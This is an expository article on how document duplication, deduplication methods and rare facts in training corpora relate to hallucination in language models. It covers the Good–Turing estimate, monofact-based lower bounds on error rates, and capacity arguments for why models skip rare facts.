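# Deduplication, repetition and rare facts in training data: effects on hallucination in language models

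## How a training corpus repeats facts, and what deduplication removes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns about the world from a training corpus, a collection of text that runs to trillions of words for current models. Some facts appear in the corpus many thousands of times and others only once. Models recall the common facts well but often hallucinate about the rare ones, meaning that they make up plausible but false statements. Developers already change how often text repeats, mainly through deduplication, which removes identical or nearly identical text from the corpus before training. They adopted it for reasons that have little to do with hallucination, so its effect on what a model gets right or makes up has to be considered separately.

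### Why a model invents a fact it has not stored

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the tokens that came next a higher probability. A base model has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions or decline questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining as density estimation, meaning that the base model learns to approximate the probability distribution that the text came from.

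Here, a fact means something that nobody can work out from other information, such as a person's birthday. A model trained on thousands of birthday statements learns that a date follows the words "was born on", but it can't learn the birthday of a person the corpus never mentions, and it may fail to store a date that did occur. In both cases it still gives nearly all of the probability to dates, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

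A model could avoid hallucinating by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting random training documents, but it would then predict text very poorly. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on the hallucination rate that depends on the share of facts that occur exactly once in training.

Researchers measure hallucination in two ways, and the results need not agree. In free generation, the model produces statements without being asked a question, and researchers measure the share that are false. In prompted recall, they give the model the beginning of a particular fact and check how it completes it. For example, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, turned a question about a television series into the unfinished sentence "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". Miao and Kearns (2025) use both measures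 in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. A model that repeats the same few hundred well-learned facts does well in free generation but may still fail on most of the facts a user would ask about, so a claim that a change to the data "reduces hallucination" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### Documents, facts and epochs

"Repetition" can mean several things in training. A document repeats when the corpus contains more than one copy of it. A fact repeats when several texts state it, even in different wording. The whole corpus repeats when training goes through it more than once, and each pass is called an epoch.

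A corpus of ten documents about invented people illustrates how much the counts can differ. This example tracks the fact that Ilse Varrando's birthday is 9 May.

1. An encyclopedia entry on Varrando, with the birthday in a long opening paragraph.
2. An exact copy of the entry on another website.
3. A copy with a different site name at the top and a new "last updated" line.
4. A magazine article on lighthouses that quotes the opening paragraph word for word.
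5. A German translation of the entry.
6. A newspaper interview that mentions Varrando's party "on the ninth of May, her birthday".
7. A news report that names Varrando and leaves out her birthday.
8. An obituary with the birthday of another person, Tomas Okkerby.
9. A rowing club's page for its member Anna Lisk: two hundred words of standard text, her name and her birthday.
10. The same club's page for Piet Orrin, identical except for the name and the birthday.

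The encyclopedia entry has one exact copy and one near copy. Varrando's name occurs in seven documents, but only six state her birthday. One epoch therefore gives the model six exposures to the fact (an exposure is one occurrence during training, in any wording). A second epoch raises that to twelve but adds no new wording. The birthdays of Okkerby, Lisk and Orrin each occur once in the data, which makes them monofacts however many epochs training runs.

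Training for more epochs multiplies the number of times each fact appears by the same factor, so it does not change the balance between common and rare facts. For example, Gottesman and colleagues trained models of three sizes for one, two, four and six epochs on the same 3.6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, reshuffling the text for each pass.

### The long tail

In real corpora, a small number of entities (people, places, organisations and the like) account for a large part of all mentions, and most entities are rare. Statisticians call such a distribution long-tailed. Gottesman and colleagues counted the hyperlinks to each entity in English Wikipedia and found that about 993,000 entities receive exactly one, another 2.2 million receive two to ten, and only 13,000 receive more than a thousand.

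Larger corpora show a similar pattern. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed 7.4 trillion tokens of training text from OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found a long tail for people, places, organisations, artworks and products. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often 215 countries and territories occur in an OLMo corpus. Even among countries, a small group that includes the United States and France occurs far more often than the rest.

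The frequency of rare facts in a training corpus is hard to measure because convenient proxies fail for them. Wikipedia page views correlate well with Mozafari and colleagues' training counts across all their entities (an average rank correlation of about 0.76), but hardly at all among the 200 rarest of each type (0.10). Counts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, are also a poor proxy. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between them and counts in a real training corpus.

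Searching the training text directly for an entity's name can miss mentions, because one entity goes by many names. A search for the "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football club "Buffalo" or "the team". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts mentions of an entity under all its names combined and under each name separately. All of these figures count mentions of an entity, but a text can mention an entity without stating a given fact about it, as document 7 shows.

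### Why developers remove copies

Web text contains a lot of duplication. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus, even though C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs. Each copy takes as much computing time to train on as the first.

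Copies also make a model more likely to reproduce training text word for word, which is called verbatim memorization. When Lee and colleagues let a model trained on ordinary web data write without a prompt, over 1% of its tokens belonged to passages copied from the training set. This copying is a problem when the passage is private or under copyright.

Test material can also leak into the training data. The wedding sentence occurs 61 times in the part of C4 reserved for testing, and 4.6% of the examples in that part have a near-duplicate in the training part, so a good score may only reflect memorization. Developers now run a separate check for this. Reflection AI deletes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test example (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

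None of this concerns whether a model's statements are true.

### How the methods find copies

**Exact matching** uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same text. Software computes a fingerprint for every document and keeps only one of the documents that share a fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, so exact matching does not remove document 3.

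**Substring matching** finds passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. Lee and colleagues join the corpus into one long sequence and sort all its suffixes (the stretches of text from each position to the end) alphabetically. For the word "banana" the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Repeated passages end up next to each other, so one pass through the list finds all neighbours that share at least their first 50 tokens. The software then cuts the passage from one of the two documents. A bare statement of a birthday takes perhaps ten tokens, far below the minimum, so it stays in the corpus however often it recurs.

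Modern corpora are so large that developers usually split them into shards and search each one separately for duplicates. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a version that deletes every copy of a passage within a shard if the shard contains two or more. With C copies spread at random over N shards, the expected number of survivors is C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1). With 100 shards, a passage with two copies keeps 1.98 of them on average, one with 100 copies keeps 37, and one with 1,000 copies keeps 0.04. This version therefore tends to delete the most repeated passages entirely, along with any fact stated nowhere else. Wang and colleagues propose a method that always keeps at least one copy, and keeps more where the passage is short or has few copies.

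MinHash finds whole documents that are nearly the same. It treats each document as a set of overlapping five-token sequences and estimates the Jaccard index of two documents, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the software hashes the sequences, keeps only the smallest values as a signature, and looks for documents whose signatures partly match. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, two documents with Jaccard index s become a candidate pair with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is 99% for s = 0.8, 30% for s = 0.7 and less than 0.1% for s = 0.5. A slower comparison then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, and confirms the match if they total less than a fifth of the longer document's length. Reflection AI still uses this sequence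 of hashing, MinHash and edit distance, and accepts some wrong deletions in exchange for speed.

Those wrong deletions can remove rare facts. Most of the near-duplicates that Lee and colleagues found in Wikipedia were automatically generated pages, such as sports results. The few words that differ between such pages are the facts, as in Documents 9 and 10.

**Semantic matching** compares documents by meaning. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) uses it on text about manufacturing. An encoder model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that documents with similar content have vectors close together. The software then groups the vectors into clusters and deletes documents whose vectors lie within a set distance of another in the same cluster. Together with MinHash, this removed about 80% of the documents. An encoder that handles several languages would probably catch the German translation.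 The interview would stay because most of its content differs from the entry's.

The table applies each method on its own to the ten documents, with substring matching in the version that keeps one copy.

| Method | What it deletes | Statements of Varrando's birthday left | Other birthdays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6 | None |
| Exact matching | Document 2 | 5 | None |
| Substring matching | The shared passages in 2, 3, 4 and 10 | 3 | None |
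| MinHash | Documents 2, 3 and 10 | 4 | Orrin's |
| Semantic matching | Documents 2, 3, 5 and 10 | 3 | Orrin's |

Applying all four in succession leaves Varrando's birthday only in the encyclopedia entry and the interview. Deduplication raises the monofact rate (monofacts divided by all observations of facts) from a third (three of nine birthday statements) to a half (two of four). It also removes one fact from the corpus entirely.

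Real corpora still contain a good deal of repetition after thorough cleaning. Wang and colleagues used MinHash to cut FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. Yet in text that had gone through MinHash, they found that lines occurring only once made up just 54.2% of the total. Lines with two to four copies made up 21.8%, and lines with more than twenty copies 11.1%. The most frequent repeats were mainly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while the less frequent ones included quotations, reposted passages and ordinary prose. Deleting the most frequent repeats should remove few facts. The less frequent ones are where a fact like Varrando's appears a second and third time, and a rule that keeps one copy of everything removes those repeats too.

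What counts as a copy also depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured the direction in which each document pushes a model's parameters during training. A document and its translation push in similar directions in more capable models, while in weaker models the direction depends mostly on surface features such as the language. A translation may therefore act as new text for a small model but more like another copy for a large one.

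### Ways to change the mix

Besides removing copies, developers can repeat chosen examples. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) first keep one document from each cluster of near-duplicates, then put copies back, up to ten per document, according to how many duplicates the original had. Their quality filters rejected both the most copied pages and the pages without duplicates more often than average, so they do not simply favour the most copied pages. Developers can also drop some facts entirely, so that the model has fewer to store, or rewrite facts in new wordings, which adds exposures without adding copies. Or they can change the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from a given dataset, so that an encyclopedia, for example, makes up more of the training data than its size alone would give it.

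Reflection AI combined four changes to the training data in one model. It deduplicated the corpus, repeated the better English web pages about 1.5 times on average and at most about twice, rewrote source material as tasks, tutorials and discussions, and set target shares for general knowledge, science and code. Nobody can tell from the finished model which change affected which answer, so researchers study this with theory and smaller experiments that alter one thing at a time.

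## Statistical theory: facts seen once and the minimum rate of error

A training corpus is a sample of what people write, and a model cannot learn the facts missing from it. The number of facts that occur exactly once in the corpus gives an estimate of the total probability of the missing facts. Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to derive their lower bound on the hallucination rate. Their theorem does not show that repeating the facts that occur once would reduce hallucination, although the bound seems to suggest it.

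### Estimating what the corpus left out

Suppose a corpus consists of 10,000 mentions of people's birthdays, each drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. The missing mass is the total probability of the birthdays that the corpus never mentions, which is also the chance that the next draw is one of them.

One way to estimate that chance is to pick one of the 10,000 mentions at random and treat it as the next one. This is fair because the draws are independent, so any of them could have come last. The fact it mentions is absent from the other 9,999 only if it is a monofact, a fact that occurs once. If 2,000 of the 10,000 mentions are monofacts, the chance is 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%. The monofact rate therefore estimates the missing mass. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

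The result is the same for a small town of 6,200 people whose birthdays are equally likely to be mentioned. After 10,000 mentions, about 2,000 people should have exactly one mention and about 1,240 should have none. Those 1,240 are 20% of the town, so the next mention has a 20% chance of being about someone not yet mentioned.

The estimate works for any distribution, including long-tailed ones. With 10,000 observations, it lies within about 6 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99% of the time, according to a formula in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. With a million observations, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points.

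### The lower bound

Kalai and Vempala treat a language model as a probability distribution over statements and let it generate without a prompt. They prove that, for any training method, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − 7/√n

- The **hallucination rate** is the probability that a generated statement is false.
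- **n** is the number of observations.
- **Miscalibration** compares the model's probabilities with the true ones, group by group. Each group contains the statements to which the model gives about the same probability. Suppose that a model gives one high probability to every fact it saw and one low probability to everything else, which makes two groups. If the seen facts have 80% of the true probability and the model gives them 95%, each group is off by 15 points. Miscalibration is half the sum of these differences, or 0.15.
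- **Facts ÷ falsehoods** is the number of true statements of the relevant kind divided by the number of plausible false ones.
- The last term, **7/√n**, allows for sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate.

The bound holds because the model has no basis for distinguishing true statements from false ones when neither appear in the corpus. A few of these unseen statements are true, but the great majority are false. If together they have 20% of the true probability, a calibrated model also assigns them about 20%. It spreads this probability over true and false statements alike, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.

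Kalai and Vempala use the example of what a person ate for lunch, where and on which day. Suppose that a corpus contains 10,000 such observations, that 2,000 of them are monofacts, and that there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.07, so at least 13% of the statements it generates about lunches are false. A miscalibration of 0.05 lowers the minimum to 8%, and at about 0.13 the bound falls to zero.

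### What the proof assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that training documents are sampled independently and that the world they describe does not change. They acknowledge that real corpora contain copies and describe a changing world. They also assume that every training document is true and contains at most one fact. False documents would probably make a model hallucinate more, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that documents with several facts could make it hallucinate less.

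The most important assumption is that nobody can infer the missing facts. Given the corpus, every statement outside it must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. Facts about a person's lunches violate this assumption if the person eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit and guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker version, which allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average one and multiplies the term for facts and falsehoods by r.

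Finally, falsehoods must greatly outnumber facts, and the 300 in the formula makes this condition hard to meet. For birthdays, the term is 300/364, or about 0.82, so the formula guarantees an error rate above zero only if more than 82% of the observations are monofacts.

The bound applies to each kind of fact separately. Kalai and Vempala expect few monofacts among the titles of books and articles, since catalogues, CVs and other papers repeat them. The theorem does not require a model to err on a fact it saw several times. Models have still often invented references, so those errors must have another cause, such as a model too small to store every title.

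Enlarging the corpus does not necessarily lower the minimum rate of error, because in many long-tailed distributions a constant share of the items occurs exactly once no matter how large the sample grows.

The general bound cannot be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in the corpus. It gives unseen statements a total probability equal to the monofact rate, spread evenly, and divides the rest evenly among the facts it saw. The algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. Unlike this algorithm, a real model can also get facts wrong that it saw but failed to store, and those errors add to the minimum.

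### Deriving the bound from a classification task

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar result by comparing generation with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are true and come from the same distribution as the training data. The other half are random falsehoods. The language model serves as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. They prove that

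error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a narrower kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true total probability.

The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. One is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/E. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

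The other mistake is to reject a truth. Suppose the rejected truths have a total true probability of 20%, so they make up 10% of the test. The model also assigns 20% to the statements below the threshold, apart from the difference δ. At most V of these statements are true, and each gets at most 1/E, so truths account for very little of the 20%. The rest goes to falsehoods, so the generation error is again about twice the classification error.

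No classifier does better on average than a coin toss for a person whose birthday never occurs in the corpus. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least about as large as the missing mass, which the monofact rate estimates.

This derivation also suggests why a base model should be well calibrated. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that if the probabilities of all statements above the threshold are multiplied by the same factor, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the loss initially changes at a rate of exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make it should end up with a small δ.

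OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. However, the test measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is not the same as calibration over freely generated statements.

### Prompts and "I don't know"

People mostly use models by asking questions, so Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts. The training data become pairs of a question and a response. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of plausible ones, and "I don't know" always counts as valid. A monofact is now a question that occurs exactly once with an actual answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

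error rate ≥ monofact rate − 2/F − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training pairs and F is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/F is only 0.005, so the bound can now cover them. In exchange, the sampling term is much larger. At 10,000 pairs it comes to 0.90, which leaves no guarantee at a monofact rate of 20%.

The table gives the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model when 20% of the observations are monofacts. "None" means the formula gives a negative number.

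| Observations | Without prompts, a million falsehoods per fact | Without prompts, birthdays | With prompts, birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13% | None | None |
| 1 million | 19% | None | 8% |
| 100 million | 20% | None | 18% |

A model may still hallucinate a great deal where the table has "None", because the sampling terms are generous allowances used in the proofs. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a base model should err on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data. This is a good approximation only for large samples.

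A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as its training text does. People who write about birthdays seldom mention the ones they don't know, so a base model seldom gives that response either. Kalai and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the error rate is nearly tight by constructing an algorithm that memorises every answered question. For a new question, the algorithm outputs "I don't know" as often as the training responses to that question would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate stays close to the monofact rate.

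Not every system has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated. Later training can move a base model toward this behavior by teaching it to decline to answer.

The extended bound also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. Users who ask more often about obscure people should expect more errors.

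### Why copying every document does not lower the minimum

Copying documents lowers the monofact rate, and therefore the bound. Duplicating every document in the corpus about the town gives 20,000 mentions and no monofacts. With a monofact rate of zero, the formula no longer guarantees any hallucination.

Yet the 1,240 people without a mention still have none, and the missing mass is still 20%. As with extra epochs, the relative frequencies have not changed, so a model that matches the frequencies in its training data has the same target as before.

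The Good–Turing estimate fails on the doubled corpus because it depends on removing one mention of a fact and checking whether the fact occurs elsewhere, and after copying, it always does. The copies are not independent draws, so the theorem applies only to the original corpus. There it holds for any training method, including one that first copies every document, so the relevant monofact rate is the original 20%.

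Doubling the corpus with new, independent mentions, by contrast, would leave only about 4% of the town without a mention. The gain would usually be smaller in a long-tailed distribution.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reduce the corpus to the set of distinct statements in it, so duplicates have no effect, and state the bound in terms of the missing mass itself. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it gives to statements outside this set. If all the training data are true, every false statement is outside the set. If falsehoods also vastly outnumber facts, almost every statement outside the set is false. With a million unseen statements for every fact, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the innovation rate is hallucination. This result does not require calibration, and it does not weaken as the corpus grows.

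Das and Srivastava tested the link with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a human and four language models judge whether the generated texts could be reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of texts that each judge rejected. This only weakly supports a claim about facts, since a text can pass as a review and still be false.

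Copying can still reduce hallucination in two ways. One is by making the model miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues' argument for a small δ uses the loss averaged over the true distribution, but a model that sees the same text repeatedly can keep lowering its loss on that text while drifting away from the true distribution. Suppose it ends up giving only 10% of its probability to unseen statements about the town, where a calibrated model would give 20%. Its hallucination rate in free generation falls by about half, and its miscalibration is at least 0.10. It has learned nothing about the 1,240 missing people, so its answers to questions about them are no better unless it also declines to answer more often.

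A second exposure could also help by improving storage. The corpus covers about 4,960 people, and a model may fail to store many of their birthdays after seeing them once. Seeing them again could improve both free generation and prompted recall. The bound has no term for this effect, so measuring its size requires experiments.

Selective upweighting, which repeats a small, chosen share of examples, also changes the relative frequencies. If 500 of the 10,000 documents each appear eleven times, their share of the training text rises from 5% to 37%. A model that matches the new mix is miscalibrated relative to the original distribution. Miao and Kearns tested both this remedy and the bound itself. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites their simulations as evidence that hallucination rises with the novelty of the training set, as the bound predicts.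 This finding supports the link between missing facts and hallucination, but it does not show that repeating examples supplies the missing facts.

### Why deduplication can create apparent monofacts

The same reasoning applies in reverse to deduplication. Suppose deduplication kept only one mention of each person in the town. The corpus would shrink to about 4,960 mentions, all of them monofacts. With a monofact rate of 100%, the formula would imply that a calibrated model hallucinates almost all the time. But the missing mass would still be 20%, because everyone mentioned in the original corpus would still be mentioned once.

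Whether to count facts before or after deduplication depends on whether the repetitions are independent. When fifty websites copy one press release, the copies amount to a single observation of its facts. Keeping them all hides a monofact and makes the missing mass look too small, so removing exact copies can improve the estimate. An interview and an encyclopedia entry that separately give the same birthday are closer to two independent observations, and removing one of them creates a monofact that the original sample did not contain.

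Deduplication does increase the missing mass when it deletes the only statement of a fact, as MinHash did with Piet Orrin's birthday. If deduplication deleted the only mention of each of 100 people in the town, the share of townspeople without a mention would rise from 20% to almost 22%.

Making facts equally frequent does not in itself raise the minimum rate of error. Kalai and Vempala's memorising algorithm gives every fact it saw the same probability, and it is still almost perfectly calibrated because the total probability it gives those facts is right. If deduplication makes a model worse at facts that remain in the corpus, it is probably because the model has fewer chances to memorise them.

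### The model that repeats one true sentence

A model that produces the same true sentence every time never hallucinates, and it satisfies the bound because its miscalibration is close to 1. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, check the classification-based version of the bound on a model that always says "I don't know". The classifier accepts only that response and rejects almost every truth, so twice its misclassification rate is about 1. The miscalibration is also about 1, so the two terms cancel.

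A model that recites its training documents is less extreme. In the town example, it assigns all of its probability to facts that together have 80% of the true probability. Its miscalibration is 0.20, just enough to offset the missing mass.

A language model can hallucinate very little and still have low average prediction loss. Kalai and Vempala consider a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, though it also hardly ever says anything useful. Its loss is at most about 6.6 bits per document higher than the ordinary model's, a small amount compared with the information in a long document.

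Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study this tradeoff without assuming calibration. They ask whether a generator that receives more and more true examples can eventually achieve both consistency, meaning that it produces no false statements, and breadth, meaning that it can produce every true statement it has not yet seen.

Suppose, for example, that an endless numbered list of statements contains at most one falsehood, and that every true statement eventually appears in training. At any point, some statements have not yet appeared, and the learner cannot tell whether one of them is false. It therefore risks producing a falsehood if it generates all of them, and omitting truths if it withholds any.

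Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is possible whenever the candidates for the set of true statements can be listed and numbered. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do, often cannot achieve both consistency and breadth. This is the case whenever a learner cannot identify the correct candidate from true examples alone.

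Their proof works by contradiction. If a generator could produce exactly the unseen truths, the learner could check any other statement by testing whether the generator can produce it. The learner would then have examples of false statements as well as true ones, and could use them to identify the correct candidate, which was supposed to be impossible. Charikar and Pabbaraju later extended the result beyond generators that write token by token.

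Consistency and breadth become possible together, for any numbered list of candidates, if training also includes false statements labelled as false, which extra copies of true text do not provide. Kalavasis and colleagues take this result as a theoretical argument for human feedback after pretraining.

Partial breadth is also easier to achieve than full breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the true statements in the long run, again for any numbered list of candidates. For collections too large for a numbered list, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some have both a minimum error rate and a maximum breadth. Accepting more errors does not raise that maximum, and accepting less breadth does not lower the minimum error rate. These collections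 are worst cases built for the proof, so they cannot be used to estimate the trade-off in real text.

Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that a model can have a low error rate even when a large share of its distinct statements are false. If a model generates 1,000 statements, of which 900 are the same true sentence and 100 are different falsehoods, its hallucination rate is 10%, but 100 of its 101 distinct statements are false. Training that repeats chosen facts could lead to this pattern, so a trial of such training needs to measure the number of distinct true statements as well as the overall hallucination rate.

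## Capacity theory: why a model skips rare facts

A model can see a fact hundreds of times and still get it wrong, a case the monofact bound does not cover. A second theory explains such errors by the model's capacity, which is how much information about the training data it can store. If a model is too small to store the whole corpus, it reaches the lowest loss by storing common patterns first and leaving out rare facts. The theory predicts that a model of a given size will not store facts below a threshold frequency, however long training lasts.

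### How many bits a model stores

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so identifying one of 365 birthdays takes about 8.5 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured in bits how much models with up to half a billion parameters learned from biographies of invented people. Each person had a pronoun and a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, which together held 47.6 bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct values. A model that is certain of every correct value has stored all 47.6 bits per person, and one that gives every possible value the same probability has stored none.

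After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth and width. At this rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly four million of these people. With only 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

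Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, are less optimistic. They trained models on a table of real companies and also found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size. This number levelled off only after about 1,000 epochs, and with fewer than about 35 epochs the models could hardly memorise any facts accurately. They estimate that memorising the 15 billion facts in Wikidata in 100 epochs would take a trillion parameters, though they extrapolate from models thousands of times smaller. The models also wasted capacity, because learning a fact in both directions (a company's registration number from its name, and its name from the number) took about as much capacity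 as learning two unrelated facts.

The proportional relationship is in dispute. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned their training settings too little. They gave tiny one-layer models up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searched for the narrowest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. Across sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the set's size. But this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and grows with the dataset. The total parameter count cannot grow as slowly as the width, because a 16-bit parameter can store at most 16 bits. Few facts in a real corpus get 40,000 exposures either, so Allen-Zhu and Li's figures are probably a better guide to ordinary pretraining.

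### Low-value text and source marking

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when useful facts make up only part of the training text. An eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they wanted the models to learn. The rest were drawn from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. Training ran eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the amount of useful knowledge the models stored fell by a factor of up to 20.

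More exposures to each useful fact recovered most of the loss. Compared with models that saw each fact 100 times without the other text, models trained with it stored a third as much after 300 exposures and about three quarters as much after 1,000.

In this experiment, facts that hardly ever recurred interfered much more with learning the useful facts than highly repetitive text did. When the other seven eighths described just 1,000 people over and over in different wordings, the models learned the useful facts as well as they did without that text. Removing repetitive text saves training time, but this result gives no reason to expect that it leaves the model more room for other facts.

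Marking the source of the useful text also helped. Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. With 100 exposures, this reduced the loss in storage capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures, the models stored as much as they had after 100 exposures without the low-value text. The models had no other information about which source was valuable. Marking the low-value text also worked but is less practical because such text comes from many websites.

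### Training as a knapsack problem

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain which facts a model stores by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A hiker with limited room should take the items worth the most for the space they use. For a language model, the space is its capacity in bits, and the value of storing something is the resulting drop in average prediction loss. The marginal value is the drop from one more bit of capacity.

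Suppose one in every 10 million predictions in training requires Ilse Varrando's birthday. Storing it takes 8.5 bits and lowers the loss on that prediction by 8.5 bits, so each bit of storage lowers the average loss by one ten-millionth of a bit. The reduction in average loss per bit stored therefore equals the fact's frequency, regardless of how many bits the fact takes up. If one more bit spent on the grammar and common phrases of web text would lower the average loss by three ten-millionths of a bit, the model predicts text better by using the bit for that.

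Gu and colleagues analyse an ideal learner that always reaches the lowest expected loss possible with a capacity of M bits. The analysis leaves out the difficulties of actual training, such as seeing a fact too few times to learn it.

They begin with a corpus of random facts that all occur equally often. If p is the frequency of each fact and H is the number of bits needed to store them all, the lowest possible loss is

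loss = C + p × max(H − M, 0)

where C is the loss that remains once every fact is stored. Each additional bit of capacity lowers the loss by p until the learner has stored everything. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to capacity, as Allen-Zhu and Li found for models trained only on biographies, and there is no threshold.

A threshold appears when the facts are mixed with web text. Let r be the fraction of the mixture made up of facts, with web text making up the rest. Gu and colleagues assume that the two parts share no information and that the loss on web text falls as capacity M grows, following C′ + A/M^α, where C′, A and α are constants and α is between 0 and 1. Loss curves measured on real models have roughly this shape. The derivation then takes four steps.

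1. A bit of capacity used for the facts lowers the overall loss by r × p.
2. A bit used for web text lowers it by (1 − r) × Aα/M^(α+1), which comes from differentiating the loss on web text. This value shrinks as capacity grows, because the learner stores the most useful patterns first.
3. Storing the facts is worthwhile only if r × p is the larger of the two.
4. The product r × p is the frequency of a single fact in the whole mix. If r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so the threshold frequency is about Aα/M^(α+1).

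The threshold frequency is thus proportional to 1/M^(α+1). If all the facts have the same frequency and it lies below the threshold, the ideal learner stores none of them, even if it has easily enough capacity for them all. Once capacity is at least H bits above the point where storing facts becomes worthwhile, the learner stores every fact. Between these two points, it stores some.

The abrupt change depends on the facts being equally frequent, so that they all become worth storing at about the same point. In a real corpus, where frequencies vary widely, models should instead store progressively rarer facts as they get larger.

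*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) also treats training as a form of compression that separates patterns by how often they occur.

### What happens when capacity doubles

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 by measuring how the loss on FineWeb-Edu fell with model size, so the predicted exponent, α + 1, is 1.283. Doubling the capacity divides the threshold by 2^1.283, or about 2.4. If a model stores only facts that occur at least 1,000 times in a corpus, a model with twice the capacity should store those that occur at least 411 times.

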